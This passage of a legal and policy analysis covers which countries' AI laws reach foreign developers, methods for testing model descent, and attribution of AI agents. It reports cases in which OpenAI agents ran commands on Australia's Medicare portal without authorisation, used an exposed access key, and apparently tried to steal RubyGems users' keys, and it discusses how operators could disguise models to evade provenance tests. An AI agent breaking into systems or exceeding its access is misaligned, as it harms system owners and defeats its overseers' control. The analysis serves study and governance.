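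Existing licences show how much the wording matters. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and forbids using even the models' output there, which looks like a clear exclusion. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights to the multimodal models from companies based in the EU, but lets Europeans use products that other firms build with them. Meta would therefore struggle to argue that it had excluded integration into products for the EU market.

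Licence terms may not be enough to exclude Europe when a developer runs the model itself, because it can see who its customers are. A developer that bans European use but bills a customer in Hamburg every month has not unequivocally excluded Europe. The guidelines don't specify whether the developer must also block European internet addresses or check what its customers sell in the EU.

The exception is fair to a developer that really wants to stay out of Europe, since a customer's breach of contract shouldn't subject it to EU rules. But it can leave the Commission with a provider that can't fix the model. The builder could at best withdraw its agent, so the rule is more useful for keeping a product off the market than for making it safer.

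### Territorial rules in the American states and Asia

California's SB 53 has no territorial clause, and its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention where training takes place. Read literally, it would cover a company that trained its model in Hangzhou and has never had a customer in California.

A court is unlikely to read it that way. Californian courts presume that state laws don't govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended them to. A foreign company also needs some connection with California before a court there can hear a case against it. This is no obstacle for the developer in the example, which works in California. The best argument for covering a foreign developer would be that it offers its model to Californians.

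When New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act, it applied to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...". The filing duties in the amended Act and in Illinois's law depend on the same three activities. "Operating" could include running a model in a Buffalo data centre only for customers in other countries, so this is one of the few rules for which server location matters.

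South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to acts abroad that affect the country's market or users. Foreign AI businesses above a certain size, such as those averaging a million users a day in South Korea, must also appoint a domestic representative. The maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a company of that size.

China's Interim Measures also cover services that a company provides to the mainland public from abroad. If a foreign service doesn't comply, the national internet regulator can have other agencies block it by technical means, without the foreign company's cooperation.

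### The tables from Melbourne

The table applies these rules to the example. The last row is Australia's computer crime law, because Australia has no AI safety law that would cover the break-in.

| Law | Main connection | Californian developer | Singaporean builder | Dealer in Hamburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Market, location of the deployer, use of output | Model provider, unless it clearly excluded the EU | System provider, and model provider if the developer excluded the EU | Deployer |
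| SB 53 | No territorial clause | Frontier developer | No duties | No duties |
| New York and Illinois | Model developed, deployed or operated in the state | Covered if the model is available there | No duties | No duties |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Effect on the domestic market or users | Covered if it affects them | Covered if it affects them | No duties |
| China's Interim Measures | Public service in mainland China | Covered only if it offers one | Covered only if it offers one | No duties |
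| Australian computer-crime law | Result in Australia | Liable only with proof of fault | Liable only with proof of fault | Liable only with proof of fault |

Most of the duties fall on the developer, and most of them apply before anything goes wrong. A developer that sells its model widely may have to describe how it manages the severe risks of a single set of weights under European, Californian, New York and Illinois law. The documents will overlap a good deal, but the definitions and deadlines differ. Reports of incidents that meet the reporting threshold go to authorities in Brussels, Sacramento and New York.

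None of these AI laws requires anyone to tell the supplier in Melbourne. The builder has only light duties in Europe, and its home country, Singapore, relies mainly on voluntary guidance for agents.

The supplier could still sue for its A$50,000 if it found out what had happened. If it sued the dealer in Hamburg, the German court would probably apply Australian law, because an EU regulation known as Rome II normally requires the law of the country where the damage occurred. An Australian court would apply the law of the place where the wrong happened. That is probably Australia too, although a defendant could argue that the wrong was a careless decision made in Singapore or California.

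### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. This case had even fewer connections to Australia, because OpenAI was running the agent itself while evaluating an unreleased model, and no Australian customer had requested the work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

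The agent failed to find the figures by ordinary means. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, says the agent first tried to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records or other personal information.

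The break-in took place on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI found it only when reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face breach, and its security team had documented it internally by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, about twelve weeks after the break-in. It used an address meant for security tips from the public.

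More delays followed in Australia. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public at a press conference in New York on 24 September.

The Australian government's first account was incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles describing the agents' visits to three other government sites as "entirely normal". OpenAI later disclosed that agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration information and survey statistics. Another model had used crafted queries to work out hidden details of a database on wildfires in New South Wales.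 Australian officials relied on a foreign company to tell them what had happened on their own servers.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised and said the company had waited to understand the facts first. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had written to their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. He also said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and had told the New South Wales government about a more recent hack within 48 hours.

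Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched its own records and found no similar cases in Australia. Nobody outside either company could easily check such an answer.

### Which Australian laws applied?

The most likely offence is "unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data", which the lawyer Blaine Hattie named in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Australia's Criminal Code applies its computer offences even to conduct entirely abroad if the result occurs in Australia, so territory wouldn't prevent a charge.

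The obstacle is intent, because for this offence a prosecutor has to prove that the accused meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Hattie points out that an agent has no legal personality and so can't hold either state of mind. The prosecutor would have to attribute both to the company, and Hattie thinks this will be very difficult when an agent does something its operator didn't direct or foresee.

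The Criminal Code gives the prosecutor some help, because a court can attribute fault to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Dana McKay, a technology researcher at RMIT, told Information Age that it is "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent misaligned when developers build models to overcome obstacles, and a prosecutor could argue the same. OpenAI also ran the model without the safeguards it normally uses in public products. But these facts are stronger evidence of carelessness than of anyone at OpenAI intending or knowingly tolerating a break-in.

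The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, written before the Medicare breach became public, considers privacy law as well as criminal law. The Privacy Act 1988, compiled by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2024), has a section on extra-territorial operation and can cover a foreign company that does business in Australia. But the Act protects personal information, and OpenAI reported that the agent had accessed none. Its rules on notifying people about data breaches also mainly bind the organisation that holds the data, in this case the agency that the agent broke into.

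That left OpenAI with no clear duty to report the incident. Jose reported for Reuters in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. This goes further than the evidence, since no court has considered the case. The same article reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI did nothing illegal.

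### Australia's planned law

On 10 November, Albanese published 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and said the government accepted all of them. The full report remains unpublished. The government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaching safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. It expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

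The published recommendations are more cautious than some headlines. The third is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Speaking to journalists, Albanese described reporting as mandatory, so the government seems to have gone beyond the recommendation. It hasn't yet announced how long companies would have to report.

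The recommendations also include a new offence of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a developer would commit this offence if its model behaved harmfully and the developer hadn't taken reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in, which would remove the obstacle Hattie describes. However, the government has yet to define how much a company must have known or how negligent it must have been, according to Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*.

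Deciding what counts as reasonable will take some work. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that a developer can prevent such hacks simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would have stopped this agent, but the agent needed the internet for its task, which was to look up public statistics online. A court would more likely ask whether OpenAI should have limited which sites the agent could reach or monitored its attempts to get around a refusal.

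The government must also decide what brings a foreign developer under the new law. If it copied the AI Act and required the developer to have placed the model on the Australian market, the law might miss a repeat of the Medicare breach, because that model was unreleased. A rule based on where someone uses the output would miss it too, because the output went back to OpenAI. Only a rule based on where the harm occurs, or where the computer the agent broke into is located, would clearly cover the case.

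Developers could fairly object that such a rule exposes them to the law of every country that hosts a website. The objection is a good one against detailed requirements for testing and documentation, which a developer can't tailor to 190 countries, but it is much weaker against a duty to tell the victim, which takes little effort once the developer has discovered a break-in. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

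### Enforcement against a foreign developer

A regulator with the right law still has to learn that something has happened. The evidence is usually on the developer's systems. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour by its models. An Australian official can't order a search of those records in California. Australia can ask the American authorities for help in a criminal investigation, but such requests tend to be slow. It can also make disclosure a condition of doing business in Australia.

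The regulator also needs a company within its reach. A country may pass laws about conduct abroad, but its officials can't enforce them in another country without that country's consent. A local office makes enforcement much easier. For example, Australia's cyber intelligence agency was able to contact OpenAI's Australian team about the Medicare breach. The EU and South Korea require representatives partly to guarantee a local contact, but a representative may not hold any of the developer's money.

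Courts seldom collect another country's fines. California has adopted a uniform law that lets its courts recognise foreign money judgments, but the law excludes fines and other penalties. The European Commission therefore couldn't use it to collect a €15 million fine from the developer. The supplier in Melbourne might be able to use it to enforce an award of damages, if the Australian court had proper jurisdiction over the developer.

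A large developer will usually pay a fine to keep its customers in the country that imposed it. The European Commission can also restrict or recall a model, and China can block a service. The effect of these threats depends on how much the developer earns in that market, so they do little to a company that never entered it. They are also weak against a dangerous open-weight model from abroad, because a regulator could have the main download pages removed but couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

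Criminal cases are even harder, because extradition applies to people, not companies, and normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. The main American hacking law also requires intent, so an Australian prosecutor who met the intent requirement under Australian law would face it again in the United States. Hawley and Murphy's bill on AI agents could make these cases easier if Congress passed it, because it would cover some developers that failed to add reasonable safeguards.

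### International arrangements

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it would set up a channel with China for AI incidents and hold regular talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides have not settled on a name for the talks. The Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

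The channel could be valuable in an emergency. An agent that breaks into a government server on its own may look like a foreign spy, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But a government can share only what it knows, and the Australian government didn't know about the Medicare breach for twelve weeks. A channel between two governments also doesn't determine whose law applies to a company or give a victim in a third country any right to be told.

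Broader forums have similar limits. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and planned a meeting in Geneva for July 2026. Governments can use the Dialogue to compare their rules, but it cannot make binding rules or decide disputes between governments.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that has nothing to do with AI, may be the most useful agreement for the supplier in Melbourne. The United States, Germany and Australia all belong to it, and its members preserve electronic evidence for one another and assist in investigations. They agree to make intentional illegal access to computers a crime. They must also be able to hold companies liable, but only for offences committed by a human, such as a senior manager or an employee whom the company failed to supervise. Investigators could use the treaty to obtain the agent's logs from California.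 But if a country's law goes no further than the treaty requires, convicting a company would still depend on finding a human who meant to break in.

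## Can a test show that one model descends from another?

Investigators can ask a Californian company for an agent's logs only if they know that the agent ran on the company's model. A model's origin is also uncertain if the competitor in case 4 denies having used the Californian model, or if nobody knows whose weights a runaway copy contains. The model itself is sometimes the best remaining evidence of where it came from.

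A test can provide evidence that one model descends from another. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the model has changed and whether the investigator can examine its weights or only prompt it.

### Exact copies

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the bank's file in case 2 has the same SHA-256 hash as the Californian developer's, the two can be treated as identical. Hashing the model's two terabytes takes about 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second.

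A developer can also sign its weights by using a secret key to produce a signature for the hash, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file, but not how the file reached its current holder. The bank's licensed copy and the stolen copy in case 6 would both pass. If the developer gave each licensee a file with a few harmless differences, it could tell from the hash whose copy had leaked.

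Hashes and signatures no longer match after any change to the file. Altering one weight in a trillion produces an unrelated hash, as does quantizing the model, fine-tuning it for a single step or saving the same numbers in another file format. A match is therefore excellent evidence of copying, but a mismatch is hardly evidence that the model wasn't copied. Investigators also need the file, and a company that runs a model on its own servers could show them one file while using another.

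### Comparing weights

Training normally starts from random numbers, so models trained separately end up with different weights, even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so much of the parent's pattern remains.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use this to test whether two models share an ancestor from their weights alone. Comparing the weights directly can mislead, because in many networks each block of layers adds its output to its input, and training gives such blocks some of the same structure even when the models are trained independently. Thakur and Khoury remove this shared structure, compare what remains across the blocks, and judge the result against scores for models known to be independent.

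On GPT-2 models and some simpler networks, the test separated descendants from independent models without error. The descendants included fine-tunes, quantized models, models with some weights removed, and models with an adapter merged into the original weights. Among ten public LLaMA-2 models, the test correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated. This result is encouraging, but ten models are far too few to establish an error rate.

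The test classes distilled models with the unrelated ones. That is correct about their weights, but in case 4 it would support the competitor's denial. The score is also the same whichever model comes first, so it can't show which of two models is the parent, or whether both are fine-tunes of a common parent. Release dates and development records would have to settle that. The test also works only on models with compatible designs.

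### The order of the training data

An investigator who can't get the weights has to rely on the model's answers. The obvious approach is to ask two models the same questions and see how often they agree, but separately trained models can agree closely if they learned from similar data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, give an example from Pythia, a family of research models. Two independently trained Pythia models had a similarity score of 0.80, while one of them and its own fine-tune scored only 0.77. An earlier test based on such scores would have declared the two independent models related, with a p-value of about 10^-5. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were in fact independent.)

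Their own test relies on the order of a model's training data. Developers usually shuffle this data at random, so an independent model is unlikely to have been trained on it in the same order. A model remembers passages from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones, and some of this difference survives fine-tuning.

The developer takes a random sample of its training passages and measures how probable the suspect model finds each one. Some passages are easy for every model to predict, so the developer divides by the probability from a reference model that it knows to be independent. It then calculates

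ρ = rank correlation between log(P_suspect(x) / P_reference(x)) and t(x)

where x is a passage and t(x) is its position in the training order. If the suspect is independent, ρ should be close to zero, because the order was random. With n passages, chance alone gives ρ a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For 100,000 passages that is 0.0032, so a correlation of only 0.02 is more than six standard deviations from zero, and the p-value is about 10^-10.

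Unlike comparing answers, this test doesn't require the developer to estimate how alike unrelated models tend to be. The developer can choose the false-alarm rate in advance, whatever data the suspect model was trained on.

Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 public fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models, with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most 10^-8 in all but six cases. Models from outside the Pythia family all had p-values above 0.1 when tested against Pythia's training orders. The test also apparently exposed a labelling error, because one widely used Pythia model matched the order of a different dataset from the one in its documentation, with a p-value of about 10^-60.

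A model can retain traces of its training order through much further training. One Pythia model was trained for 70,000 steps and then for 70,000 more, and the test still gave a p-value of about 10^-66. A firm that doubled a model's training in this way would far exceed the EU's one-third threshold and become the provider of a new model, but the test would still link the new model to the old one.

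The test failed most clearly on three fine-tunes of the smallest Pythia models in the sample. All three predicted the original training text much worse than their parents did, so whatever hid their origin from the test had also damaged them.

A positive result doesn't strictly prove that anyone copied weights. *TokenPrint* (2026), a study of how well outputs reveal a model's relatives, notes that the Pythia models share their training data and its order but not their weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that Pythia models of four sizes all matched the same order. A suspect could therefore argue that it trained its own model on the developer's data in the developer's order. This would rarely be believable, since few companies publish the order, but it could be a real defence for a model built from fully open research materials.

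That secrecy is also the main practical obstacle, because an outside investigator can't run the test without the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some documents, such as the Wikipedia articles. They estimated that testing a model through a commercial interface would cost only about $180 at OpenAI's prices in May 2025. If the interface returns only text, the investigator can estimate the probabilities from repeated answers.

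They also tried to identify a model using only text it had already written. One method searches that text for phrases from the original model's training data and tests whether they come disproportionately from late in the training run. For an unmodified Pythia model, this took over a million tokens of text to get a typical p-value below 0.05. The other method repeats the last part of the original model's training with the data reshuffled, then checks which version of the model assigns the text the highest probability. It can work with a few hundred tokens, but most of those experiments used tiny models, and the results for a 7-billion-parameter model varied widely.

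### Several ancestors at once

A fine-tune of a fine-tune has two ancestors, and an investigator may have dozens of candidates. Testing each candidate separately raises the chance of a false match. If each test has a 1% chance of wrongly identifying an unrelated candidate as an ancestor, and the errors are independent, 50 such tests have about a 39% chance of producing at least one false match.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares all the candidates together. The researchers give every model the same 100,000 unfinished sentences and record how often each candidate's next token differs from the target's. Suppose the parent differs on 30% of the sentences, the grandparent on 40%, and three unrelated models on 60% each. The procedure tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. It shuffles the candidates'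 scores on each sentence 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data produce such a close match. They rarely match as closely as the parent does, so the procedure adds the parent to the set of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the other four. It adds the grandparent next, then stops because none of the remaining three is closer than chance would explain.

A second version compares the meaning of the answers instead of the exact tokens. Both versions produce a set of models that is meant to include every true ancestor with a chosen probability, usually 95%. Qiu and colleagues tested them on 455 models from Hugging Face with up to 3 billion parameters. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the procedure found both in 96% of cases, and its sets contained 2.1 models on average. So it seldom added an unrelated model, at least when the researchers had picked the unrelated candidates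 at random.

The guarantee limits how often the procedure misses an ancestor, but not how often it wrongly includes another model. The proof also assumes that the true ancestors are the candidates whose answers are closest to the target's, which is what an investigator would need to establish. The two independent Pythia models show that this assumption can fail. Qiu and colleagues found that when a target had one ancestor or none, larger candidate pools made the results worse because they were more likely to include similar models from the same family.

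They also propose using the p-value as a "non-infringement score" for a company that denies copying. In their tests, it averaged above 0.85 when no ancestor was in the pool and fell almost to zero when one was. But a high p-value means only that no candidate stood out, which could also happen if the test used too few sentences or the pool left out the real parent. A court therefore shouldn't read 0.85 as an 85% chance of innocence.

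### Shared wrong answers

If two pupils make the same unusual mistakes in an exam, that suggests copying, while shared correct answers are only weak evidence of it. Scholars of old manuscripts use similar reasoning to work out which text a scribe copied from. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies it to language models.

They start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions, since a fixed set of options makes answers easy to compare however a model words them. The source model answers each question four times with the options in different positions. The researchers keep a question only if the source usually chooses the same wrong option, prefers it clearly enough, and an unrelated model usually doesn't choose it. They then select the best 40 and put them to the suspect, again with four arrangements of the options:

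score = matching answers / (40 × 4)

In one example, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained to follow instructions matched 39 of the original model's 40 selected answers, while a separately developed model from the same company matched 10. The difference was much smaller on 40 random questions, where the two models matched 32 and 21 answers.

The main experiment used 56 public models in seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. The test detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When Zhang and colleagues changed how the models were deployed, for example by adding instructions or retrieved documents, the test detected 93.5%. Four older methods found between 7% and 19% of the related pairs in the main experiment. Much of the gap between them and the new test came from the formatting that chat services add to a user's question. Without that formatting,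 the best older method found 82% and *Stemma* found 90%.

A match in Zhang and colleagues' test shows only that two models belong to the same family, because they counted any two members of a family as related. *TokenPrint* has a similar limit. In a pool of 32 models, it narrowed the possible relatives of each distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to a small group, but it could not reliably identify the exact parent from outputs alone.

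### Merged, compressed and distilled models

| Test | Merged | Compressed | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and Khoury | Detects adapters folded into the original weights | Detects quantized and pruned models | Separates them from weight descendants |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Sample included averages of several fine-tunes | No quantized models in the sample | No students of the tested models in the sample |
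| Qiu and colleagues | Not in the benchmark | Not in the benchmark | Included under fine-tuning, without separate results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven models, no separate results | Seven quantized models, no separate results | Six models, no separate results |

A test can fail completely on one kind of model without the published totals showing it. In the *Stemma* experiment, the test missed 12 of the 98 related pairs, and the six distilled models also accounted for 12 of those 98. The missed pairs may have involved a mixture of models, but the totals don't rule out that the test missed every pair involving a distilled model.

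One of the six, described as "distilled", began as a Mistral model, and its maker trained it further on answers from a version of DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues counted it as a relative of Mistral, whose weights it inherited, and not of DeepSeek-R1, its teacher. A correct match would therefore give no evidence about the link between student and teacher, which is the one that matters in case 4.

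None of these studies shows that a test could prove that relationship. The Californian developer might do better with ordinary evidence, such as records of an account that collected a billion tokens of answers. If a court ordered the competitor to disclose its training data, the developer could also check that data with the methods for recognising a model's text. A billion tokens would be ample in principle, but nobody has shown that those methods work on text from a model of this size.

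### Checking what a service runs

Sometimes a model's ancestry is undisputed, but it is unclear whether a service uses the model it claims to. The Singaporean builder in case 5 might buy access through a reseller that quietly substitutes a cheaper model. To check for this with the method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), an investigator sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, collects many answers from each, and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The study released a million answers from five models, including quantized and watermarked versions, so that others could develop better tests.

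*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer well-known models. It tested eight combinations of provider and model on mathematics, science and safety. The models that one provider sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed significantly from the official models' answers in both mathematics and science. A second method, which identifies models from their typical responses, gave broadly consistent results.

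This kind of test is closer to a hash than to a test of descent. It can detect a substitution or heavy compression, but a positive result doesn't show whether the replacement is a fine-tune of the promised model or unrelated to it. A negative result shows even less. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers. The provider could also change models the next day.

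Repeated checks produce false alarms too. At the usual 5% significance level, an honest provider that undergoes 20 independent tests will fail one on average.

### Deliberate disguise

Most of these results describe models whose makers weren't trying to hide anything. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operator of a suspect model hasn't adapted the model or its interface to the test. They acknowledge that someone who knew where the questions came from could weaken the test, and suggest taking questions from several collections or using private ones. Private questions would be awkward in court, since the accused company would reasonably want to examine them.

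The test based on training order doesn't depend on secrecy, and the models that most clearly escaped it had lost quality. But their makers probably weren't trying to escape it, so this doesn't show how much quality a model would have to lose if someone were determined to make it escape the test.

An investigator should therefore trust a positive result more than a negative one. Researchers have measured detection rates least for thieves and firms breaking a licence, even though those are the most important cases.

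### Searching two million models

Suppose a regulator wants to find every derivative of the Californian model in a public collection of 2,000,000 models. There are 2,000 true derivatives. The regulator has a test that detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true flags = 0.95 × 2,000 = 1,900

false flags = 0.01 × 1,998,000 = 19,980

The test flags 21,880 models, and under 9% of them are derivatives. The regulator would send about ten mistaken letters for every correct one, even though the test correctly classifies 99% of the models it examines.

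| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,900 | 19,980 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,900 | 1,998 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 1,900 | about 200 | 90.5% |

The false-alarm rate has to fall to just below 0.1% before most flags are correct. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because it would add only 100 true flags.

The *Stemma* experiment can't show that its test is accurate enough for such a search. With 672 unrelated pairs, a false-alarm rate of 1% means at most six false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% means less than one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 independent unrelated pairs with no false alarms. The 672 pairs aren't independent, because the same models appear in many of them.

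A regulator could still use a test like this as a first filter. Checking one model took 38 seconds on a single chip, excluding the time to load the model. Two million checks would take about 21,000 chip-hours, or $42,000 at $2 an hour, although larger models would cost more. The regulator could then compare the weights of the 21,880 flagged models with those of the original. If that second test also detected 95% of derivatives and wrongly flagged 1% of other models, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 1,805 true derivatives and 200 other models would remain flagged.

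The training-order test could avoid most of this difficulty. If the regulator flagged only models with p-values below 10^-8, it would expect 0.02 false alarms in the whole collection. But the regulator would need the developer's training order and would still miss some derivatives.

### A dispute over one suspect model

The same test can be much more persuasive when there is already a reason to suspect a particular model. A test with 95% detection and 1% false alarms multiplies the odds of descent by 95:

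odds after the test = odds before the test × (0.95 / 0.01)

Suppose an engineer left the Californian developer for a rival, which released a very similar model two months later. If a judge puts the chance of copying at 50% before seeing the test, a positive result raises it to about 99%. If the judge starts at 10%, a positive result raises it to 91%. For a model picked at random from the collection above, the chance starts at one in a thousand, and after a positive result it is again under 9%.

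How the developer found its suspect therefore matters. If it searched two million models and sued the maker of one that matched, it can't present the match as though it had suspected that company before the search.

The 1% false alarm rate also has to be measured on models like those in the dispute. Researchers usually measure false alarms on a broad mixture of unrelated models, but the rival's most plausible defence is that it trained its own model on much the same public data. The test could wrongly link models like that far more than 1% of the time.

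### What a regulator or court would still need

The strongest tests need the suspect model's weights, or at least the probabilities it assigns to text. A firm that denies being a provider might also deny that the European Commission's powers to demand information and evaluate models apply to it. In a private lawsuit, the original model's developer would have to persuade a court to order access, and the rival would want an independent expert to run the tests so that the developer didn't get its weights.

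The investigator also needs a trustworthy copy of the original model. A dishonest claimant could alter its "original" after seeing the rival's model, or search for a training order that happened to fit it. Although hashes can't detect descent, a developer that deposited a dated hash of its weights and training order with a regulator at release could later prove that it hadn't changed either.

Someone then has to set an acceptable error rate before the test begins. A regulator choosing which companies to question can tolerate more mistakes than a court deciding whether to impose a fine. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing enforcement on their scores alone, and recommend considering them alongside development records, licences and other technical evidence. For any of these tests, the agreed rate should be based on results from closely similar but independent models, with separate figures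 for fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled models.

Even a perfect test of descent would not settle which legal duties apply. In the EU, it could show that the firm in case 3 started from the Californian model, but not whether the firm used more than a third of the original training compute. For that, the Commission would need the firm's training records. California's SB 53 imposes no duty based on descent alone. A test would have been much more useful under the vetoed SB 1047, which would have held the original developer responsible for copies and cheap fine-tunes. New York's repealed distillation rule would also have required proof of a link to the teacher model.

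In case 6, a test could show that a runaway copy came from the Californian developer, but not who took the weights. It also could not distinguish the runaway copy from the bank's copy, or one agent from another among a thousand running on the same weights.

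## How can a running agent be told apart from others and tied to someone responsible?

A test of descent can at best lead an investigator to a model, and thousands of agents may be running on that model for different people. The investigator still has to find out which agent acted and who set it to work. In May 2026 the operators of RubyGems, a repository where programmers share code packages for the Ruby language, did not even have a model to test. They had only the accounts and packages that the intruders left behind.

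### What the RubyGems packages revealed

Infobae's *Todos buscaron al hacker durante cuatro meses* (2026) reports that on 11 May, new accounts began to appear on RubyGems every two or three minutes, along with many junk files. The RubyGems team stopped new registrations for four days. Security firms named the campaign GemStuffer but couldn't explain it, because many of the packages contained only pages from British local council websites, which anyone could already read. Joseph Edwards, an analyst at the security firm Socket, suspected an AI because of the speed and the names, but for four months nobody looked for the source at an AI laboratory.

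In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the attack to agents that OpenAI was running internally. They worked from the public packages, more than 2,000 from 11 and 12 May and another 83 from 18 June. They couldn't see OpenAI's records, so they didn't know why the agents had chosen this method.

Some of their evidence is weak by itself. They ran a sample of the packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which classed the sample as entirely AI-generated. As they acknowledge, this doesn't point to any particular company. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as the author, and one listed a Gmail address that began with "openai". These details point more specifically to OpenAI, but anyone who wanted to blame the company could have added them, and so could a customer who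 had built an agent on an OpenAI model.

The best evidence that the RubyGems agents were OpenAI's is their similarity to the agents that had taken over a German wiki, which OpenAI had already confirmed were its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the RubyGems agents had accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. Both groups also used r.jina.ai, a service that fetches web pages, which 1,397 of the packages mention. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the similarity to the wiki agents more convincing than the names.

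However, Xakep's *Агентов OpenAI связали с атакой на RubyGems* (2026) makes clear that the 49 shared files come from the June uploads. The agents behind the much larger number of uploads in May sought different files, mostly from British local government. Those files resembled the wiki agents' targets, and the May agents also retrieved them through r.jina.ai, but anyone can use that service. Judging by the packages alone, the attribution is therefore stronger for June than for May.

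OpenAI's reply removed most of the doubt. The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* quotes OpenAI as saying "our agents used the RubyGems platform" to reach the internet and retrieve public information. The company said this appeared to have happened during a training run in which the agents had ordinary office tasks, such as filling out spreadsheets.

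But OpenAI confirmed less than the researchers alleged. Kitts and colleagues say that the agents also ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, which builds documentation for Ruby packages, and tried to steal other users' access keys through an unknown flaw in RubyGems. OpenAI described the tasks as "benign" and, according to Infobae, couldn't verify the attempt to exploit the flaw. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempts had succeeded and couldn't determine whether AI agents had created or published the packages.

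It is well established that OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, but the claim of attempted theft still depends mainly on the researchers' reading of the code. The agents' own labels are no better as evidence of intent than "oai" is as evidence of identity. Willison quotes a comment in one package that begins "malicious crawler/exfil", and other files had names such as "evil", but the package's apparent purpose was to collect council documents from Southwark in London.

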